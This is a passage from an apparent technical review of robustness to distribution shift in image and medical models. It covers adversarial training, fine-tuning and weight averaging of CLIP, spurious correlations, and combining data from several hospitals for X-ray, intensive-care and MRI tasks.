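Maini and colleagues found wider transfer in one easier case. When they left ℓ2 perturbations out of joint training on MNIST, accuracy under a standard ℓ2 attack dropped by only 2 points. The remaining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations probably covered much of what an ℓ2 attack can do, which fits the earlier finding that transfer depends on how similar the training and test alterations are.

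They also tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of common distortions. The ordinary network scored 66.0%, the ℓ2 specialist 82.7%, and the three joint networks between 70.8% and 76.8%. Training on more types thus gave lower accuracy on these unseen distortions than training on ℓ2 alone. Much of the difference is a general loss of accuracy, since the joint networks were also 6 to 9 points worse than the ℓ2 specialist on unaltered pictures.

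Non-adversarial methods can also improve robustness to unseen attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy. In Kang and colleagues' tests, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's score against unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised its ordinary accuracy. Pre-training a larger network on a billion Instagram pictures raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both scores are far below the 50.7 from ℓ2 adversarial training.

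In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with eight new attacks, and the ranking changed. The new version reports plain accuracy under attack, which was 1.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 13.9% for the best adversarially trained one. DINOv2, a large vision transformer that Meta pre-trained on a broad collection of unlabelled pictures, scored about 27% without adversarial training. This was slightly above the 25.8% of a smaller vision transformer trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. DINOv2 was also more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 86.1% compared with 76.8%.

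Broad data explains only part of the improvement over ResNet-50, and better design and training methods account for a large part of it. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a modern convolutional network trained only on the usual ImageNet pictures, reached 17.7%, and a smaller version trained with extra ImageNet pictures reached 19.2%. Both ConvNeXt networks got every picture wrong under ℓ∞ attack, so a network can become more robust to several unseen attacks while remaining defenceless against the most commonly tested one.

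### Natural shifts

Adversarial training would not obviously help with natural shifts, since no attacker chooses the pictures, but it sometimes seems to help a great deal when measured by effective robustness. In the survey by Taori and colleagues, adversarially trained networks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on video frames, and one reached 22.7 points on ImageNet-R. But the networks' relative robustness on the video frames was −8.5 points, which means they labelled fewer frames correctly than the same networks without adversarial training.

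Both figures can be true because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, which also lowers the accuracy that the fitted line predicts under shift. If the original network was on the line, its predicted accuracy on the video frames fell by about 15 points after adversarial training, while its actual accuracy fell by only 8.5 points.

The ResNet-50 results of Hendrycks and colleagues show how the gap can become so large on renditions. Adversarial training made that network worse on both photographs and renditions. The original network's odds of a correct answer were about 21 times as high on photographs as on renditions. The adversarially trained network got 74.9% of the photographs right, so the same ratio would put it at 12.6% on renditions. It scored 31.4%, nearly 19 points higher.

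The effective robustness has some meaning, since an ordinary network with 75% accuracy on photographs would probably do much worse on renditions than the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training may make a network rely more on broad shapes, which drawings preserve, and less on fine detail. For the video frames, the requirement to label neighbouring frames correctly could also contribute to the effective robustness, since these frames often differ by small changes of the kind adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. But someone who needs correct labels would still choose the original network in both cases.

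### Reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training can also make a network more dependent on features that stop predicting the label after a natural shift. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied linear regression with core features, which belong to the object, and spurious ones, such as a picture's background. They found that ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversarial training increased reliance on the spurious features, while ℓ∞ training did so only if the spurious features were larger in scale than the core ones.

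An example with two features shows why. Let the core feature equal y and let the spurious feature almost equal y in the training data. Ordinary training puts all the weight on the core feature, so the weights are (1, 0). Weights of (½, ½) predict y nearly as well, and they are safer under some attacks. The most an attacker can change the prediction is the perturbation limit multiplied by:

- the largest weight for an ℓ1 attack, which falls from 1 to 0.5
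- the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an ℓ2 attack, which falls from 1 to 0.71
- the sum of the weights' sizes for an ℓ∞ attack, which stays at 1.

ℓ1 and ℓ2 training therefore favour splitting the weight between the two features, while ℓ∞ training gains nothing from it. If the spurious feature is twice as large, so that it almost equals 2y, a weight of ½ on that feature alone is enough. The sum then falls to 0.5, and ℓ∞ training also prefers the spurious feature.

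If the spurious correlation in the original example reverses in a new domain, the spurious feature almost equals −y. The weights (1, 0) still predict y, but (½, ½) now predict about zero whatever the label is. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can reduce robustness to natural shifts, particularly those that change spurious correlations. They also found that a spurious correlation that persists in the test data can improve adversarial robustness, because the attacker has to disturb a second source of information.

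### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Nearly every adversarially trained network in these experiments lost accuracy on unaltered pictures. The loss was less than 1 percentage point for the mildest training that Kang and colleagues tried, and about 4 points for the CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. A ResNet-50 that Kaufmann and colleagues tested on ImageNet lost more than 21 points, falling from 76.1% to 54.5%. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is inherent to adversarial training.

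Tsipras and colleagues argue that robustness can be at odds with accuracy. They devised the data model with one strong and many weak features that Tramèr and Boneh later used. With the numbers above, the weak features give 99.9% accuracy on ordinary data, but an ℓ∞ attack can reverse them. A classifier that resists the attack has to rely on the strong feature, which is right only 95% of the time. More data would not close this gap, because the gap comes from the distribution.

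Raghunathan and colleagues instead attribute the drop in accuracy to limited data. In their view, a network has to learn the right answer for a whole region around each picture, and the training set is too small for it to do this well. One result from Tramèr and Boneh fits this explanation. Their joint networks reached 100% accuracy in training on CIFAR-10 but withstood both attacks on only about 60% of new pictures. The networks could therefore resist both attacks on the training pictures but had difficulty generalising to new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised the training pictures because they could not find features that resist both attacks, which would also fit the view of Tsipras and colleagues.

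*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) varied the amount of data, training on all three perturbation types with 1,000 to as many as 10,000 pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10. More pictures reduced errors on both unaltered and attacked pictures, so limited data is at least part of the problem at these small sizes. This result does not settle the dispute, because both kinds of error would be expected to fall under either view. An experiment that settled it would have to show whether the gap between adversarially and ordinarily trained networks disappears as both get more data.

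## Experiments that fine-tune a broadly trained model on narrower data

If broad training data make a network robust, fine-tuning it on narrower data should remove some of that robustness. These experiments also test whether a network can improve on ordinary photographs without getting worse at sketches and unusual viewpoints.

### CLIP adapted to ImageNet

As described earlier, Radford and colleagues retrained CLIP's last layer on ImageNet, which raised its accuracy there but not its average accuracy under shift. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) repeated this experiment and also fine-tuned every layer. The zero-shot CLIP model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on five natural shifts. Retraining the last layer changed these scores to 85.2% and 72.6%, and fine-tuning every layer changed them to 86.2% and 68.6%. Fine-tuning every layer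 therefore scored one point higher on ImageNet than retraining only the last layer, but four points lower under shift.

Effective robustness can fall just because ordinary accuracy has risen, but another experiment by Radford and colleagues shows that this is not the full explanation. They retrained the last layer on between 1 and 128 labelled pictures per class. With 16 per class, the new classifier matched the zero-shot one's accuracy on ImageNet but was clearly less robust, so it must have labelled fewer shifted pictures correctly.

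*Interpreting CLIP* reports that OpenCLIP networks become less robust after fine-tuning on ImageNet, but their robustness remains significant.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, by Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, measured how robustness changes during fine-tuning. They took networks pre-trained on Google's JFT collection and fine-tuned them on ImageNet, fine-tuned others on CIFAR-10, and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, test sets made by repeating the original collection process, peaked partway through fine-tuning and had disappeared by the end. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness.

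Accuracy on the shifted pictures kept rising during this time, but more slowly than the line predicts. Some effective robustness remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R at the end.

The peak was higher when the pre-training dataset was larger, which is consistent with Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that the quantity of data matters most. Andreassen and colleagues say that variety also helps, but they isolated only the effect of size, by pre-training on random fractions of JFT.

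They also tested a JFT network on ImageNet by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Like zero-shot CLIP, this network was not fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, although the JFT network's ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. JFT has no captions, so this is further evidence that CLIP's captions are not essential to its robustness.

Preserving a model's performance on its old task was not enough to preserve its effective robustness on the new one. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet's test set while it learned CIFAR-10. When Andreassen and colleagues mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but retained no more effective robustness than it had without them.

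### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation, based on the output layer. Most of a network turns a picture into features, and the output layer turns those features into a label. A new task usually needs a new output layer, which normally starts with random weights. Fine-tuning then changes the output layer and the features together, but changes the features mainly for inputs like the fine-tuning data. The output layer comes to suit the changed features, so it works less well on other inputs, whose features have changed less.

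A small network with two inputs shows how this happens. Suppose the right answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. The network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. Pre-training has produced a perfect feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v = 2 would give the right answer for every input. But in the fine-tuning data x₂ is always 0, as if it measured something that varies in sketches but not in photographs.

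Linear probing, which trains only the output layer, gives v = 2. Full fine-tuning that starts from v = 0 raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The fine-tuning data don't affect b₂, which stays at 1. The network therefore computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right for all the fine-tuning data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.

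Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pre-trained features are perfect, then under mild conditions linear probing makes no error on shifted data, while full fine-tuning makes some error at every point in training. If the features are imperfect, linear probing does worse than full fine-tuning on ordinary data because it can't correct them.

They then compared the two methods on ten shifts, using networks pre-trained with CLIP and in other ways. The last column gives results for a two-stage remedy, which trains the output layer alone and then fine-tunes the whole network.

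| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted data, average | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Photographs, clipart and paintings, after training on sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of Africa and Europe, after training on North America | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10.1, after training on CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

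On average, full fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher than linear probing on ordinary data but 6.9 points lower under shift. It did better under shift only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets designed to be as close as possible to the fine-tuning data. The theory predicts this, since fine-tuning should change the features of nearly identical pictures in the same way.

The two-stage remedy did at least as well as both other methods on all ten shifts, and had the best average on ordinary data. In the small example, its second stage would start at v = 2 with no error left to correct, so b₁ would stay at 1. In the real networks, the remedy changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning with early stopping still did worse than linear probing, averaging 61.3% compared with 67.1%, even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose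 the stopping point and learning rate.

A random output layer can't be the whole explanation, however. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier instead, and their network still lost nearly 5 points under shift. The zero-shot classifier was far from the best output layer for ImageNet, which may have allowed fine-tuning to distort the features.

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

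Wortsman and colleagues found that they could recover the lost accuracy without any further training. They averaged each weight in the zero-shot network with the same weight in the fine-tuned one:

θ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁

Here θ₀ are the weights before fine-tuning, θ₁ are the weights after it, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network of the usual size, so it takes no longer to run.

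| Test set | Zero-shot (a = 0) | Averaged (a = 0.5) | Fine-tuned (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 89.4% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 64.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 71.1% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 79.9% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 76.9% | 68.6% |

The averaged network beat both of the others on all six test sets. A network of this design can therefore match the fine-tuned network's accuracy on ImageNet without losing CLIP's accuracy on sketches or household objects. The fine-tuned network did worse on those images because of how fine-tuning changed its weights.

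The choice of a may still involve a much smaller trade-off, because the best value differs between test sets. But on each set, a = 0.5 gave an accuracy within about 1 point of the best. The gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy is wider for the averaged network (9.9 points) than for the zero-shot one (3.2 points), but only because averaging raised ordinary accuracy more than shifted accuracy.

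Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network that does no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging works here because one network was fine-tuned from the other, and accuracy stays high at every point on the line between their weights.

The improvement is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two classifiers' outputs. The classifiers make different mistakes, and the fine-tuned one is more confident on ImageNet while the zero-shot one is more confident under shift. The average therefore tends to follow whichever classifier is more reliable on a given image. This is similar to the rule in the two-cue example that detects the shift and switches weights.

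Averaging also helped on six other shifts, including satellite images, wildlife cameras and video frames. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on shifted data by 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unshifted data by at most 0.3. Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification, and the method needs a pre-trained network that can make predictions for the task before fine-tuning.

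Their results also show how hard it is to avoid the loss by choosing better settings. Two learning rates, which control the size of each training step, gave accuracies 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on shifted data. A developer who tested only on ImageNet could not reliably tell which network was more robust.

### Recent fine-tuning methods

*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that plain fine-tuning still severely lowers both accuracy on shifted data and zero-shot accuracy on other tasks. To counter this, it preserves the geometric structure of the model's image and text embeddings. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* keeps CLIP's original training objective, matching pictures with text, during adversarial fine-tuning. It builds on an earlier finding that this objective works better than the usual classification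 loss for ordinary fine-tuning.

Combining these remedies does not always bring further gains. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on partly masked images and found that averaging the resulting weights with those of the zero-shot model may not improve accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data at the same time.

Preserving a model's original abilities can also reduce its performance on the new task. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned SigLIP and another pre-trained network to search narrow collections of similar-looking items. Fine-tuning without restrictions gave the best results on the new collection but badly damaged search on others. Penalising changes to the weights did little to prevent this damage. The paper's method, which uses ImageNet pictures to help preserve the network's original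 abilities, gave the best balance between performance on the new collection and on the others.

Adversarial robustness is a third goal, alongside ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaced the layers of the original CLIP models step by step with layers from versions that others had adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Adding the fine-tuned middle and deep layers lowered accuracy on both unaltered and attacked pictures of flowers, food and cars. The paper concludes that these layers had overfitted to ImageNet's objects and recommends changing only the early layers. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) claims to improve ordinary accuracy by 10.8% and adversarial accuracy by 13.5% when fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, while keeping accuracy under distribution shift at 57.0%.

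### Unfamiliar inputs and biased data

Preserving the pre-trained features helps only if they contain the information required for the shifted task and the network keeps using it. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, distinguishes two reasons why a fine-tuned network fails. Its inputs may be unfamiliar, as when a network fine-tuned on daytime photographs has to label night scenes. Or the fine-tuning data may be biased, for example by a spurious correlation between sea turtles and the sea, so that the network fails even on kinds of pictures it has seen.

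Cohen-Wang and colleagues show in a simple model why pre-training should help with unfamiliar inputs and not with bias. A linear classifier starts from weights w₀, which come from pre-training, and training on the new data ends at

ŵ = w* + P⊥w₀

Here w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, and P⊥w₀ is the part of the starting weights in directions where those data do not vary. In the example with two inputs, the fine-tuning data would determine the weight on x₁ whatever its starting value, and the weight on x₂ would keep its pre-trained value. Pre-training can therefore improve predictions when x₂ starts to vary. But if the fine-tuning data contain a misleading link between x₁ and the label, the classifier learns it regardless of how it was pre-trained.

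To test this on images, they altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned pre-trained vision transformers on each version. Two of the changes introduced a bias without adding a new kind of picture. In one, a colour tint often matched the class in training but not in the test. In the other, the classes that were common in training were rare in the test, and vice versa. The remaining two changes tested the networks on pictures unlike any in the fine-tuning data, either tinted or upside down. Compared with a network trained from scratch, the pre-trained networks had almost no effective robustness to the biases but substantial effective robustness to the unfamiliar pictures.

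Pre-training did help in one case, when 90% of the training pictures had a tint that matched their class. This exception fits the same explanation, because pictures with a random tint were then so rare that they were almost unfamiliar, and a pre-trained network may learn more from a few examples.

Natural shifts gave a similar but less certain result. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet pictures from shifted ones, and used it to divide each shifted set into pictures that resembled ImageNet's and pictures that didn't. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, 55 pre-trained networks had much higher effective robustness on the pictures that didn't. But only 162 of nearly 51,000 sketches resembled ImageNet pictures, so one network's accuracy on them has a margin of error of up to 8 points. On ImageNetV2, no network had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness,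 not even one pre-trained on 2 billion captioned pictures.

"Unfamiliar" here means unlike the fine-tuning data, so much of the benefit on sketches may come from sketches in the pre-training data. Broad pre-training can be of little use for inputs that are missing from the pre-training data too. Radford and colleagues found almost no pictures resembling MNIST's handwritten digits in CLIP's training data, and zero-shot CLIP labelled only 88% of those digits correctly, fewer than a simple classifier trained on MNIST's raw pixels.

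### Correcting the fine-tuning data

If pre-training and bias correction solve different problems, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, where a network must handle images from later years and from regions that are rare in the training data. They fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 to help with the later years, and retrained the last layer with equal weight on every region to reduce bias. Each step gave some effective robustness in the worst region, and the two together gave more. The two steps also mostly corrected errors on different images, as expected if they address different causes. However, the retraining used validation images from outside the original training distribution, so some of its benefit may have come from those images rather than from the equal weighting.

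The most striking result from Cohen-Wang and colleagues comes from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other colours, but 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men. A network can therefore do well on average by using gender as a clue, while mislabelling many blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and hair colour the model classified least accurately. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch.

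They then made a training set of 64 pictures, all of women. Half were original portraits, and half were copies in which an image-editing program had changed the hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, so the model could not use age, expression or background as clues, because these were the same for both labels. The same CLIP model was accurate when fine-tuned on these 64 pictures, and far more robust than when fine-tuned on the whole collection.

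The small set contained no men, but the pre-trained network generalised to men better than networks trained from scratch did. Networks trained from scratch on edited portraits also became robust, but needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. The edited set therefore removed the bias, and pre-training supplied much of the variety the set lacked. The method depends on knowing which feature should decide the label and being able to change only that feature, which is easier for hair colour than for a tumour on a tissue slide.

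## Medical data from several hospitals

Medical collections usually record the hospital or scanner each item came from, so researchers can test models on real shifts without altering images or guessing what a web collection contains. Three studies that combined data from several sources had seemingly contradictory results. Adding a second hospital's chest X-rays often made a classifier worse for some patients, adding other hospitals' patient records helped or hurt depending on the hospital, and adding MRI scans from other scanners nearly always helped.

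### Adding a second hospital's X-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and treated each collection as one hospital. They trained one network to detect a condition using one hospital's images, and another using that hospital's images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. They repeated this for every combination of four starting hospitals, three possible second hospitals and nine labels, which made 108 comparisons.

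Compton and colleagues divided the test patients into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded the network's accuracy on the group where it was lowest. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 pairings (43%). This is surprising because the first network had trained on only one of the two hospitals in the test, while the second had trained on both. When they kept the total number of training images the same, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other pairings came from having more images.

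They propose that the cause is a spurious correlation between hospital and disease. Diseases are much more common in some collections than in others. For example, 9.25% of the images in CheXpert show a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), compared with 0.31% in PadChest. Scanners and local procedures also leave marks on the images, so a network trained on both collections can use those marks as evidence of disease.

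Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 patients at hospital A are ill, but only 100 of 1,000 at hospital B. At both hospitals, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. A network trained on hospital A learns to answer "ill" when it finds a shadow, which is right for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones at both hospitals. But at hospital B, 80 ill patients and 180 healthy ones have a shadow, so a network that trains on both hospitals and can recognise B's scanner will make fewer mistakes if it calls everyone at B healthy.

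| Training data | Ill at A | Healthy at A | Ill at B | Healthy at B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Hospitals A and B | 80% | 80% | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| A and B, with disease equally common at both | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The second network is more accurate on average but misses every ill patient at hospital B, so whether the added data helped depends on the measure. Compton and colleagues cite an earlier X-ray study by Zech and colleagues in which training on two sources raised average accuracy on a test set containing both.

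Several results support this explanation. A model that relies on the hospital should be more accurate for ill patients where the disease is common and for healthy patients where it is rare, and less accurate for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found that pattern in 37 of the 47 pairings that got worse. For most diseases, the damage was also greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one, as in the example.

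A simple classifier that used only the features of a disease-detecting network identified an image's hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals the network had not trained on. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease. Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the X-ray, picked the right one of the four collections 73% of the time.

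The effect also depends on how easy the disease is to see. Extra data almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart but often lowered it for pneumonia, although both are much more common at some hospitals than at others. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on the hospital's marks when the disease is easy to recognise. In the example, if the shadow appeared in 95% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, 95 ill patients and 45 healthy ones at hospital B would have a shadow, so "ill" would be the better answer for a shadow at both hospitals.

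Even so, these networks did poorly on worst-group accuracy, which is a strict measure. Their median was 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Different hospitals may also label the same finding differently, and Compton and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the shortcut.

### When balancing helps

To correct for disease being more common at one hospital, Compton and colleagues made it equally common at both in the training data by discarding images, mostly of patients without the disease, from the hospital where it was rarer. In the example, they would keep B's 100 ill patients and only 100 of its 900 healthy ones. A shadow at B would then indicate disease in 80 cases out of 100, and the network would go back to using the shadow.

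Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 pairings where adding a second hospital's data had done harm, but only 33 of those 45 balanced networks beat the network trained on one hospital. Over all 108 pairings, the share in which a second hospital's data did harm fell from 43% to about 19%.

Balancing was much less reliable where adding the second hospital's data had already helped. It lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of those 61 pairings, probably because it discarded useful images. Balancing helped most when the disease was far more common at one hospital than at the other, and it was harmful less often when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size.

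Balancing can also fail when an image only partly reveals which hospital it came from, because hospital and disease may still be linked among images that look alike. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, which was also the condition for which the networks' features identified the hospital least accurately (93%, compared with about 99%).

### Choosing which hospitals to add

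Even without a shortcut, adding data from another hospital makes the sample larger but less relevant. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate its patients' average score on a blood test, and individual scores have a variance of 1. With 100 of its own patients, the expected squared error is 1/100 = 0.01. Adding 300 patients from a hospital whose average is 0.1 higher reduces the random error to 1/400 = 0.0025, but shifts the estimate by three quarters of 0.1, which adds 0.075² ≈ 0.0056. The total error falls to 0.0081, so the extra data improves the estimate. If the other hospital's average were 0.2 higher, the total would instead rise to 0.025. The extra data would also make the estimate worse if the difference were 0.1 but the first hospital had 1,000 patients of its own and added 3,000, since the error would rise from 0.001 to about 0.006.

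Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, model how the shift grows as a developer adds one source after another. In their simplest case, the divergence δ between the training and test data is an average weighted by the number of records:

δ = (n₁/n) · δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) · δ₂

Here n₁ of the n training records come from the first source, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the two sources' divergences from the test data. If the first source has 1,000 records and a divergence of 0.1, and the second has 3,000 records and a divergence of 0.5, the weighted average is 0.4.

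Real sources don't always combine this simply. A hospital with mostly old patients and one with mostly young patients may together resemble the test hospital better than either does alone. For a broad family of divergences, the mixture is never further from the test data than the weighted average, and may be closer by some amount c. Shen and colleagues prove that a new source of n_k records increases the divergence, or at least doesn't reduce it, if

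δ_k − c · n/n_k ≥ δ

where δ_k is the new source's own divergence and δ is the divergence of the training set that includes it. A new source therefore has to be further away than the enlarged training set by a sufficient margin before the proof guarantees harm to the match. The proof covers only the shift, not the benefit of a larger sample, so a developer still has to find the break-even point by experiment.

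To choose sources, they propose a score that needs no full training run. As in Ben-David and colleagues' estimate of divergence, a simple classifier learns to tell a candidate hospital's records from the test hospital's. Here the records include whether each patient died. The classifier estimates the probability that each of the candidate's records came from the candidate, and the score is the average of these probabilities. They suggest adding the hospitals with the lowest scores first, because those hospitals' records are the hardest to tell from the test hospital's.

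Shen and colleagues tested this on a task that predicts death in intensive care, with 1,500 training patients from each of 12 American hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Adding one particular hospital's records raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. At the hospital known as 199, a simple model had these results:

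| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The order is what the rule predicts, but the evidence for it is modest. The correlation between the score and the loss from training at one hospital and testing at another had a magnitude of only 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The score was still a better predictor than differences in patients' age, race, sex and death rate, which did not significantly predict the loss. Shen and colleagues tried the full selection rule at only two hospitals. For one type of neural network, even data from the three least similar hospitals slightly improved the result at one of the two.

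A better average did not always mean better results for every group of patients. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83% at one hospital, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues think these swings are probably due to the small number of patients in some groups.

Other intensive-care studies support parts of this account. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), AUC sometimes fell by more than 0.2 when a model was applied to data from a source it had not trained on. Training on several sources reduced this drop, but only about as much as training on the best single source did. The paper suggests that one large collection did well because it covers so many hospitals that almost any test hospital resembles at least one of them. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine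 learning models in healthcare* compared a European hospital with an American collection and found outside data useful only when local data were scarce or unavailable, as in the blood-test example.

### Training on varied MRI scans

*Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (Lin and Heckel, 2024) studies image reconstruction rather than diagnosis. An MRI scanner measures the wave patterns that make up an image, and measuring only some of them makes the scan faster. A network then reconstructs the full image from, for example, a quarter of the usual measurements.

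Lin and Heckel first trained networks on pairs of different sources, such as knees and brains, or strong and weak magnets. A single network trained on both sources did as well on each as a network trained on that source alone. The same held when they halved the combined training set, so the extra images don't explain the result.

An older reconstruction method does show such a trade-off. It has one adjustable number that controls how strongly it simplifies the image. On one kind of knee scan, a setting of 0.01 gave a similarity of 0.792 to the true image, and 0.001 gave 0.788. On another kind, 0.01 gave 0.602 and 0.001 gave 0.609. No single setting was best for both. A neural network can instead adapt to the scan it receives, as the switching rule does in the two-cue example.

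In their largest experiment, Lin and Heckel trained on 13 datasets with about 413,000 image slices in total and tested on four others. The table gives the results for VarNet, the strongest of their three network types. The score measures how much the features that a separate pre-trained network computes from the reconstructed image differ from those it computes from the true image, so lower is better. They also used a more standard score, with similar results.

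| Test data | Trained on knees | Trained on brains | Trained on all 13 datasets | Trained on the test dataset's own source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees (in the training data) | 0.209 | 0.246 | 0.210 | 0.209 |
| Brains (in the training data) | 0.226 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| CC-359 brains, side view | 0.306 | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 |
| NYU knees | 0.201 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Stanford, various body parts | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 |
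| M4Raw brains, new contrast | 0.344 | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 |

Wider training improved the result on all four new datasets, with almost no loss of performance on the original two. On the CC-359 brains, it closed nearly nine tenths of the gap between the better narrow network and a network trained on that source, but on the M4Raw brains it closed less than a tenth. With wider training, a second type of network produced somewhat stronger artefacts on the original knees and brains than networks trained only on those.

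Some of the new datasets were more like the training data than others. The 13 training sets included CC-359 scans sliced in two other directions, so the network had already trained on images from that scanner. They also included M4Raw scans with other contrasts (scanner settings that change which tissues look bright), but these did not help much with the new contrast. Lin and Heckel found that reconstruction improved as the training data included images more similar to the test images, which agrees with the results on web photographs and sketches. The 13 datasets together are also several times larger than either narrow dataset, so this experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

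Varying one property of the training scans, the fraction of measurements taken, also helped. A network trained on scans with a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the measurements matched, to within 0.001 in similarity, four networks that each specialised in one of these fractions. On scans with a third of the measurements, which none of these networks had trained on, it scored 0.912 and the best specialised network scored 0.906. A network trained on scans with a third of the measurements scored 0.921.

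Later narrow training undid some of the benefit. When Lin and Heckel fine-tuned the broadly trained networks on one of the four new datasets, they improved on that dataset but got worse on all the others. Long training on a single source had a similar effect, even without fine-tuning. After 15 passes through the data, a network trained on one kind of brain scan got steadily worse on knee scans while still improving slightly on brain scans. Stopping early avoided most of this loss.

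Fine-tuning can still be the right choice for a hospital that needs only one kind of scan. *Accelerating Stroke MRI with Diffusion Probabilistic Models through Large-Scale Pre-training* (2026) reports that when the hospital had few scans of its own, broad pre-training followed by light fine-tuning worked better than training on all the data together. Too much fine-tuning made the results worse.

### Why reconstruction may avoid the shortcut

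The X-ray and MRI results probably differ because the hospital's marks can predict different things in the two tasks. In the X-ray task, they help predict whether a patient has the disease, because disease is more common at some hospitals. In MRI reconstruction, the network has to produce an image, not a disease label, and it can use the scanner's identity mainly to infer how much noise to expect and how the measurements were made. Using that information should improve the image for both ill and healthy patients. This is an inference that none of the three studies tested.

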